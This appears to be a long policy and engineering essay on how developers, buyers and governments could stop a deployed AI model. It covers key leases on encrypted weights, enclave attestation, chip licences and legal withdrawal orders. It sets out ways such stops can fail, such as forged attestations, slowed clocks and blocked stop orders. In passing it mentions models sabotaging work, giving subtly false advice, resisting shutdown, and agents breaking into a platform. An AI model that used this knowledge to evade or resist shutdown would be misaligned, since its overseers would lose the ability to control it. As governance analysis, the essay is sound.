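A military that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will still work the next day. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The Pentagon told the appeals court that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. An enemy who stole the means to send a stop command could also use it when it would do the most harm. Foreign governments that depend on American models have similar worries.

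A developer still has good reasons to want an off switch. It may learn of a fault in the weights from other customers or its own tests before the military does. Soldiers and analysts might also trust a model most when they have little time to check its answers.

The harm a remaining copy could do depends on the type of danger. An agent on an air-gapped network can't attack computers on the internet or copy itself to a rented server, and members of the public can't use the model there to plan a crime. If the developer fears either of these dangers, it can reasonably stop the public services first and deal with the disconnected copies afterwards. But an air gap doesn't protect against a model that deliberately sabotages its work or gives subtly false advice. In that case, a copy that helps to choose military targets could be the most urgent one to stop.

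The developer and the buyer could agree that the developer warns of a problem and the buyer decides whether to stop the model. Air forces already work this way with aircraft makers, which can report a dangerous defect but can't ground a military fleet. The emergency clauses suggested for cloud partners could be used here with small changes. The person on call would be an officer with the right clearance, and the deadline would apply to the buyer's decision. Developer staff with clearance could watch any deletion.

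The buyer could also keep a second model from another developer approved and loaded. Its work could then continue when it blocked the first model, though with some loss of quality. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. If those suppliers' models are already on the same network, a commander has less reason to refuse a stop.

Even a duty to talk to the developer can cause distrust. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. Anthropic denied wanting such a role and offered contract language giving up any veto over operations. A warning line should be easier to accept, because the Pentagon could listen to the warning and keep the model running.

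## Locking model weights with keys the developer controls

A developer could encrypt a model's weights before delivering them to a cloud partner, so that the partner's copy is unreadable without a key. If the developer also ran the service that hands out the key, it could withhold the key to stop the model without waiting for anyone at the partner to read a message or approve a change.

The most complete form of this design is a key lease, a permission to decrypt and run the weights that expires after, say, an hour unless the developer renews it. Companies already sell most of the parts needed to build this, mainly to keep thieves from copying weights and to keep cloud staff from reading prompts. No developer seems to have said publicly that it uses such keys to revoke a partner's copy.

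### How a server gets the key

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and anyone who controls the server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the server's operating system can't read. Mathematical methods for calculating with encrypted data also exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), rules them out as too immature for large models.

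The paper describes how an enclave gets the key. The developer first encrypts the weights and uploads them. The partner can keep the encrypted files in ordinary storage because nobody there can read them.

The partner then starts a small program, the loader, inside an enclave. As it starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loader, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The hardware signs this hash with its own secret key. The signed result, called an attestation, lets a remote party check which software the machine is running.

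The loader sends the report to the key service, along with a temporary public key for encrypting messages that only this loader can read. The key service checks the report's signature and compares its hash with those the developer has approved. If both checks pass, the service uses the temporary key to encrypt the key that unlocks the weights, and sends the result back. The loader can then decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

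*Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of NVIDIA's published design for running closed models in customers' own data centres, adds a random number to each exchange, and the report must include that number. Otherwise an operator could record a valid report from an approved machine and resend it later from a different machine.

### Who must be trusted

When a partner operates the hosting, the developer has to trust the partner with a usable copy of the weights. Encryption lets the developer trust the partner less, but the developer then has to place some trust in other companies.

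| Party | What the developer relies on it to do | How a stop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the processor and accelerator | Sign only true reports | A thief steals the signing secret and forges a report |
| Programmers of the loader | Keep decrypted weights inside the enclave and erase them on time | A flaw lets someone copy the weights out |
| Partner | Protect the building and the machines | Someone attacks the hardware directly |
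| Operator of the key service | Follow the developer's release rules | An administrator releases the key anyway |

Under this design, the partner can still switch the machines off, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* still relies on the operator for availability. Either the developer or the partner could therefore stop the model without the other's cooperation.

NVIDIA's stated protections exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing. That is a serious gap here because the partner houses the machines. The partner may also have designed the hardware used to verify them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list AWS's Nitro system among the technologies that can isolate and attest a program. If Anthropic used Nitro to check a server on Bedrock, it would be relying on Amazon's equipment to verify Amazon's own server. An outside firm, NCC Group, has reviewed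 Amazon's claim that its staff can't get into Nitro machines. That review helps, but it can't rule out later changes.

Keys controlled by the developer would make it much harder, though not impossible, for a cloud partner to refuse to stop a model. Today a partner can keep a model running by doing nothing. With keys, it would have to break into its own enclaves or forge a report, and it could not pass either off as a slow legal review. The keys would work best against the most likely problem, a partner that hesitates or whose staff are asleep.

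The partner also has to trust the loader, since customers' prompts pass through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the partner both be able to read the source code, and that the build be reproducible, so that each can compile the program separately and get an identical file. Without that check, the company that compiled the program could have added something missing from the source code.

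If the developer replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old version's hash on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Similarly, a developer that introduces leases would first have to remove every loader without an expiry check from the list, because those loaders would keep running after the lease ended.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. They were concerned mainly with theft, so the last column is an inference.

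| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness | Use for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's account on the partner's cloud | Convenient, with built-in support for enclaves | The partner, or a thief with an administrator's login, could change the release rules | The developer can refuse, but the partner could technically override it |
| Developer's own machine elsewhere | The partner can't change the rules | The developer has to build and protect the service, and connect it over an outside network | Best of the three |
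| Inside the enclave with the model | The key never leaves the enclave | Difficult to build, and some enclaves have no permanent storage | Poor, unless the enclave also needs permission from outside |

Keeping the key inside the enclave therefore protects the weights best from theft but makes it hardest for the developer to stop the model. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, meant for models with dangerous capabilities, effectively require the key to stay inside the enclave. But if the enclave already has everything it needs to run the model, the developer can't stop it by withholding anything. The developer could solve this by having the loader require both the local key and a short-lived permission that the developer issues.

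The paper also suggests keeping the key service of an especially risky model offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives attackers fewer chances to reach the service, but it would not suit short leases, which need a service that is always available.

In NVIDIA's design, the key service runs in the customer's data centre. The model provider sets the rules for releasing the key, but whether it can change them in an emergency depends on its connection to that data centre and on who administers the service.

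### Refusing a key does not clear the memory

A server needs the key only while it loads the weights. Once they are in memory, it can keep answering requests even if the developer disables the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider disables a model's key and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". A server that is already running would presumably keep answering requests until it restarts, which could be weeks later.

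Under a lease, if no renewal arrives before the deadline, the loader stops the model and erases the decrypted weights from the memory of both the processor and the accelerators. It must also erase the key, or it could decrypt the stored files again.

After that, the partner has only encrypted files. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, all copies of these files become unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. This partly solves the problem of verifying a removal from a distance, because the developer only needs to be sure that its own keys are destroyed. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store stolen encrypted weights for years until someone finds a way to break the encryption.

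The method also works only if the partner has no unencrypted copy. A developer that has already delivered a model unencrypted would have to start encrypting with its next model, or persuade the partner to delete the old copy and accept an encrypted one.

### How long a lease should be

Suppose every server holds a lease of length L and renews it when it expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly. When the developer starts refusing renewals, the time left on each lease is somewhere between zero and L. All the servers therefore stop within L, and they take L/2 on average.

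An outage of the key service has the same effect as a refusal. If the outage lasts for a time D, shorter than the lease length L, every server whose lease expires during it stops. If the leases are evenly spread, that is a fraction D/L of the servers. With 60-minute leases, a 15-minute outage stops a quarter of them. Each remaining server then has to handle a third more traffic, and if the servers don't have that much spare capacity, customers' requests fail.

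| Lease length | Last server stops within | Average server stops after | Share stopped by a 15-minute outage | Renewals per minute for 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | All | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | All | 67 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 25 per cent | 17 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 per cent | 4 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 1 per cent | Fewer than 1 |

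Short leases on the keys let the developer stop a model quickly, but they also make every fault in the key service disruptive. The developer can't avoid this by letting servers continue whenever the service is unreachable, because a partner could then keep the model running by cutting the connection.

Renewing leases early lets servers survive much longer outages. Suppose each server renews its lease every r minutes, well before the lease runs out. At any moment it has between L − r and L minutes left, so an outage shorter than L − r stops no servers. A longer outage, of length D up to L, stops a fraction (D − (L − r))/r of them. With 60-minute leases renewed every five minutes, servers could survive an outage of 55 minutes. However, early renewal also makes a deliberate stop slower on average. The last server still stops within an hour, but the average one takes L − r/2, or 57.5 minutes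 instead of 30.

The developer can get most of that speed back if the key service can send a signed stop order. Each server would contact the service every five minutes and receive a new lease, a stop order or no answer. A server that received a stop order would erase the weights immediately, while one that received no answer would keep running until its lease expired. The developer could then stop all the servers within five minutes, and in two and a half minutes on average. A partner that deliberately blocked the order could delay the shutdown of its servers by at most an hour.

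With 60-minute leases at every partner, the stop in the invented four-partner example would take at most an hour instead of 245 minutes, even if nobody read the developer's message. But leases can't shorten the time the developer takes to decide, which probably accounted for much of the delay in June 2026.

### Clocks and updates

If the loader takes the time from the partner's machine, an operator could make a lease last longer than intended by slowing the clock, or by pausing the enclave and resuming it later. The loader therefore needs a time source that the partner can't change, or a fresh signed time from the key service before it resumes work.

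A lease could also limit how many tokens a server produces instead of how long it runs. A lease for 36 million tokens would last an hour on a server that produced 10,000 a second, and ten hours on one that produced 1,000. An operator would then gain nothing by tampering with the clock, but the developer would no longer know exactly when a lightly used server would stop.

Routine maintenance could cause unintended stops. In NVIDIA's design, updating a measured part of the system changes its hash, and the key service withholds keys from the machine until someone has reviewed and registered the new version. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* applies this rule even in emergencies. An operator may restart or replace a failed machine, but the machine must still pass the check before it receives the keys. If a partner updated its servers without telling the developer, the servers could begin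 to fail their checks within the hour.

### One service that controls everything

An attacker who took over the key service could shut the model down at every partner. If the attacker also had the encrypted files, they could approve a malicious loader and steal the weights. A developer that uses a key service as an off switch therefore has to protect that service about as carefully as the weights.

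The developer could run several copies of the service that renews leases, so that a single failure would not matter. A stop would then have to reach every copy, because any one that kept renewing leases would keep servers running. A better arrangement might require permission from any two of three independent services. If each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, two or more are down together about 0.03 per cent of the time. Real services might share software or an internet provider, which would make simultaneous failures more common. Any two services could stop the model by refusing permission, and a thief who took over one could not grant permission alone.

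Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) reports that the company was exploring similar designs for privacy, in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. A partner might more readily accept a key lease that did not depend on the developer alone, but each additional party would also need to be reachable at night.

After an outage, the servers that stopped would need to attest again and reload the weights. Loading should be quick. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured transfer speeds of about 10 gigabytes a second into each protected accelerator. At that speed, a model of 1,000 gigabytes divided among eight accelerators would load in 12.5 seconds, not counting the time to start the machine and read the files from storage. The greater danger is that thousands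 of servers would contact the key service at once and overload it, much as restarting software overloaded a database during Google's outage in 2025.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without the protection on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. In a well-configured system, the protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its output on four accelerators and about 3 per cent on eight, because more data had to cross encrypted links between chips.

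Standard software did much worse, with losses of 30 to 40 per cent in some set-ups. Most of the loss came from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the accelerator, which added about 12 microseconds to each command. In an artificial test, one step of generating text took 2.41 times as long with protection when the processor sent about 181 separate commands, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one package.

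Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low figures. Their paired tests are a sound way to measure the delay, though, and other results also suggest it is small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, found a delay of just under 1 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs, using an unaudited prototype. Neither result includes the time added by leases, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time. Renewing a lease takes only a short message every few minutes, however, so it should add very little.

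If each server lost 3 per cent of its output, a partner with 1,000 servers would need about 31 more to make up the difference. That is a real expense, but it seems small for a dangerous model.

### Which clouds and chips support it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer enclaves that can attest the software they run. Key services can be set to release a key only to an approved enclave. Red Hat (2026) describes Trustee, an open-source project that provides both the attestation check and the key service. Protecting the accelerators is harder. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips have built-in protection, and Google Cloud introduced a preview of virtual machines with protected NVIDIA chips. Google also extended its security hardware to its own accelerators, called TPUs, from the sixth generation onward, so that only attested programs run on the trusted machines.

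In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It is unclear whether Amazon's Trainium chips now do. A company can instead attach an unprotected accelerator to an enclave on the main processor, but data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

### What developers have said

Anthropic has described its plans in the most detail. According to its 2025 post, it was building a small trusted loader for its own inference servers. Most of the server software would stay outside the loader, so engineers could change it often without endangering the weights. The loader would run only programs that Anthropic's build system had signed after several engineers had reviewed them. Anthropic still relied on its computing providers to protect the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides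 one machine among several users. It said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would follow.

If a partner such as AWS used this loader, it would need Anthropic's signature for its own improvements to the inference software. That would slow the partner's engineers down, but it would also give Anthropic more control than an off switch would. Anthropic has suggested that the loader might one day run only requests signed by a safety classifier. This could prevent a partner from selling the model with the safeguards removed.

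Neither the post nor the paper mentions key leases. The paper recommends removing a retired enclave's access to the key, but the purpose is to prevent theft. Later events suggest that Anthropic could not stop its models by withholding keys in 2026. In June it asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5, which it would not have needed to do if it could have withheld the keys, though it might have asked anyway out of courtesy. Its technical witness in the Pentagon case also swore that the company had no remote "kill switch" on the military's systems.

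Google goes further with Gemini in customers' own data centres. One version runs in protected virtual machines with remote attestation, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a press report, quotes an apparent supplier of another version as saying that the machine loses the model when it is switched off and "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong". After tampering, the customer reportedly has to send the machine back. These features respond to what happens at the machine, and nothing in the description suggests that Google can trigger them remotely.

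NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that SpaceXAI plans to put its models in customers' data centres with similar protection. NVIDIA lists "emergency disablement of key release" among the procedures that operators of such systems should prepare. This is probably the closest published documents come to a developer-controlled stop, but it is a chip maker's recommendation, and it blocks only servers that still need the key.

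Other products use the same hardware for customers' privacy. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a Cohere service that hides prompts and answers from whoever runs the machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds of this kind by mid-2027. If they do, they will already have enclaves and key services in daily use, so adding an expiry date would be a much smaller step.

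### Licences for the chips

Some researchers propose building the lease into the accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a cryptographic licence that permits a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. In a version from RAND, the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

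*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design that would be harder to bypass. Thousands of small security blocks, spread over the chip, would each check for a current authorisation and disable an essential function without one. An attacker would have to defeat many of these blocks instead of one central lock. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, a small fraction of the many billions on the chip.

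No such chip seems to be on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware off-switches as largely theoretical and says that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the old ones. It also cites a commercial precedent for the licensing part, which is that Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

A chip licence would be a clumsy way to stop one model. The same accelerator can run Claude at one time and Gemini at another, so denying it a licence would block both. The partner could also move Claude to chips that still had a licence. A key lease would suit a developer much better because it applies to the weights, whichever chips they run on. Chip licences would suit a government or treaty body that wanted to limit computing in general, which is the use that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*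 (2025) describes.

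## When governments order a model withdrawn

A government can order a cloud provider to withdraw a model even if the provider's contract with the developer doesn't require it to. An order could also override Microsoft's licence to run OpenAI's models. But each legal power over AI models covers only certain companies, and most existing powers are aimed at developers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic, which then had to ask the cloud providers for help.

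### The legal basis of the June order

Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS can send such letters confidentially and without consulting the public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

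According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreigner in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second citation odd, because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

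A more basic criticism is that using a model remotely may not be an export at all. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer travels to France. Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest thing to control under export law. But a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly affect users of Anthropic's own service, who never receive the weights. The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. It would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were so weak that only a ban on all foreign access would be enough. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

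For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only when there is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government might reply that a rival can use distillation, questioning a model many times and training a copy on the answers. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Claude one.

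The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's output is informational material, which American law protects from some controls. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, so the courts may never have to decide the case.

### Did the order bind the clouds?

Such a letter creates a licence requirement for the company that receives it. BIS is not publicly known to have sent one to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but these letters are confidential. The export rules also forbid anyone to help with a violation, or to deal in an exported item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. News outlets reported the order on the night of 12 June, so a partner that kept offering the model after that would have had trouble claiming not to know about it.

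It is less clear that a partner's own sales would have broken the rules, since only Anthropic had been told it needed a licence. BIS could have settled the matter by sending each partner a letter or publishing a rule that applied to everyone.

The criticism about remote access is weaker where a partner holds the weights abroad. If AWS kept a copy of Fable 5 in Stockholm, somebody had exported the model itself from the United States in the ordinary sense. Bedrock's longer list of regions on 1 July might suggest that AWS also copied the weights to Ireland and Tokyo while the controls were in force. If so, the copying was the kind of transfer the letter was meant to prevent, whether or not any customer could use the model.

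Customers could also be at risk. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider still sent their requests to the two models through "managed services or secondary platforms", and to keep records of when they lost access. Otherwise, a business with foreign employees could have been using a model it thought was off.

### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

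The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are finished products, and Article 93 presumably uses the words in the same sense for models. A withdrawal prevents companies in the supply chain from offering the product. A recall also covers products already in use, which are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. A suspension would be enough to disable a model. Returning it would require a removal, since a partner that sent the weights back but kept a copy would not have returned the model.

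The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents or testing the model. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Under the EU's product-safety rules, which the Act borrows here, a company usually gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In urgent cases the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act sets no deadline for completing a withdrawal, so the Commission would have to set one in its request.

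These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The Commission does not seem to have used Article 93 since then.

Article 93 applies to the model's provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. For Claude that is Anthropic, even when Amazon runs the servers. If Amazon were slow to act, the Commission could fine Anthropic, which would have to rely on its contract with Amazon to get the model withdrawn. The Act's duties for distributors cover companies that supply AI systems, so they may not apply to a cloud that only serves a model. A partner can become a provider by modifying a model heavily. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used for the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

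The power also covers only the EU market. Amazon could comply by refusing European customers while continuing to run the same weights for American ones, perhaps from a data centre in Ireland.

### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. The developer would have controlled the shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce the requirement. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* therefore overstates the government's role when it calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use.

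Early versions of the bill defined a full shutdown as covering all copies of a model and its derivatives. Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, objected that a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer and might stop publishing weights to avoid the liability. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the definition. In the final text, a full shutdown meant ending the training of a model and the operation of the model and its derivatives where these were "controlled by a developer". The text also exempted models obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which is how most open models are shared.

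Amazon's copy of Claude would have been a hard case. Amazon negotiated its agreement with Anthropic, so the exemption for standard licences would not have applied. But Anthropic can't log in to Bedrock's deployment accounts, so it could have argued that it did not control the copy. If Anthropic has a contractual right to demand that Amazon stop running the model, a court might still have treated that right as a form of control.

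SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines customers used to train or run their own models. That requirement fits Claude in Foundry when it runs on Azure, but it fits Bedrock poorly because Amazon runs the model itself. Neither clause might therefore have covered the copies that are hardest for a developer to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

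### State laws since the veto

California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains no shutdown clause. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they would respond to a serious incident. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer could satisfy the law with a plan that barely mentioned its partners' clouds.

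New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 covers employers' use of AI in hiring and other staffing decisions, not model withdrawals. No official in the three states seems to have a specific power to order a cloud to switch off a model.

States may soon have less room to add rules of their own. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

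### New proposals in Washington and London

Several members of Congress have proposed shutdown laws since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists three besides the one the Senate blocked in September. None seems to name cloud providers, but the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) may still cover some. In Britain, a group of MPs wanted to let ministers give orders to data centres, as set out in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

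| | AI Kill Switch Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
| Who must obey | Companies that run a very costly model, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Operators of data centres |
| Trigger | An incident such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
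| Preparation | Ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down | Shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister and regular exercises |
| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours, while the order stays in force; then a federal appeals court | The High Court can review enforcement action and award compensation |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Failing to prepare is a criminal offence |

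The American definition depends on who operates the model and sells access to it. Amazon does both for Claude on Bedrock, so it would probably be covered if it earned enough. The bill would then solve much of the developer's problem, because the department could write to Anthropic and Amazon on the same day. The department could also check the result through audits and inspections, which a developer can't do on a partner's machines. The maximum fine is more than the roughly $15 million a day in fees that Anthropic's partners would together lose if every Claude model stopped.

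Read literally, however, the bill would have exempted Fable 5 in June, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The department could correct this when it makes the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires. The bill also requires a company that receives an order to preserve the weights. This helps investigators, but it would prevent a developer that feared theft from having a partner's copies deleted.

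The two events that the bill's sponsors cited might not have triggered it either. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that these were the events of 12 June and the Hugging Face breach. In June, the model had not resisted shutdown or killed anyone. The breach began in an OpenAI test, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes what happens in structured testing. On 26 November the bill was still in committee.

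The Senate's version would give the government less power. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast vote on 16 September. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

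The British amendment covers data centre operators, so it would apply to the hyperscalers' British data centres whatever their contracts said. But it would do little to stop British users from using a model. If a minister ordered the model shut down in London, a service that routes requests around the world could still answer those users from another country. The power is better suited to an emergency in which an AI system is using British machines to attack something.

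Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* noted in May that the government had not endorsed the amendment. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government put forward its own amendment on AI and cyber incidents on 19 October, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, apparently discusses the same clause, describing it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Under the clause, a foreign developer could be treated as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model. It is unclear whether ministers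 could use the clause to order a model withdrawn.

### The case for ordering clouds directly

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power, because there are few of them and they already control the machines. These companies could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what their customers are doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them. A related 2024 paper, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

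The argument seems even stronger for partner-operated hosting than for rented machines. Amazon knows exactly which of its servers run Claude because it put the model there, whereas a cloud that rents machines to a developer may not know which model is running on them.

A direct order would also work if the developer did not cooperate. The developer might deny that its model was dangerous, or its leaders might disagree about who was in charge, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The partner could act without judging the technical dispute, and could tell its customers that the law required it to. But officials would need an up-to-date list of every company that holds a copy, with a contact at each. They would also need a secure way to send the order, since a forged one could do as much damage as a forged request from the developer.

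### The case against

If officials misjudge a danger, an order to every cloud at once would spread the mistake faster. In June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse its decision. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials used it "too aggressively or without clear standards".

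*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards for restricting a model. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if its rivals have the same one. The first standard avoids pointless bans, but officials need to know what every other model can do, and may find out too late. The second is easier to apply but could cover almost every leading model. Hoefer objects that the government chose between them in a single private order. The government already tests models before release, but it has not published which results lead to which restrictions.

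An order can also be political, or appear to be. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith, but a partner ordered to stop a competitor's model under such conditions might wonder whether its own models would be next.

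Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of that protection by requiring the department to send Congress a report on each order and by allowing the company to go to court. But if the department ignores a company's petition for five days, the petition fails automatically. A temporary order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within a few days would be fairer to the company and no slower in an emergency.

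### Reactions in Britain and Europe

The June order showed customers outside the United States that the US government could take away a tool they relied on, for reasons unrelated to them. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical weakness. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, talked about building British strength in technologies "that no one else can do without" but did not directly address national security.

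British politicians have not agreed to go much further. The House of Commons rejected a clause on reliance on foreign technologies by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Smith warns that regulation will make foreign developers slower to offer Britain their models. She cites research that found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

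The European Commission said of the June order that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News. In a survey of British and European firms by Proton, 74 per cent feared losing access to services. Proton, a Swiss company, had an interest in that result because it sells alternatives to American services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and has a similar interest, welcomed the proposed British kill switch. But he told ITPro that dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries a kill switch.

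The EU is working on a Cloud and AI Development Act, which deals with the same dependence, though it is not a response to the June order. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* describes changes that two members of the European Parliament proposed on 12 November. The changes would require private companies in critical sectors to assess which of their activities need a cloud service with a higher level of assurance. A hospital might then move its records to a European cloud that no American official could switch off. If the hospital also wanted to use Claude there, Anthropic would still have to supply the weights to that cloud, and an American export order could forbid Anthropic from doing so.
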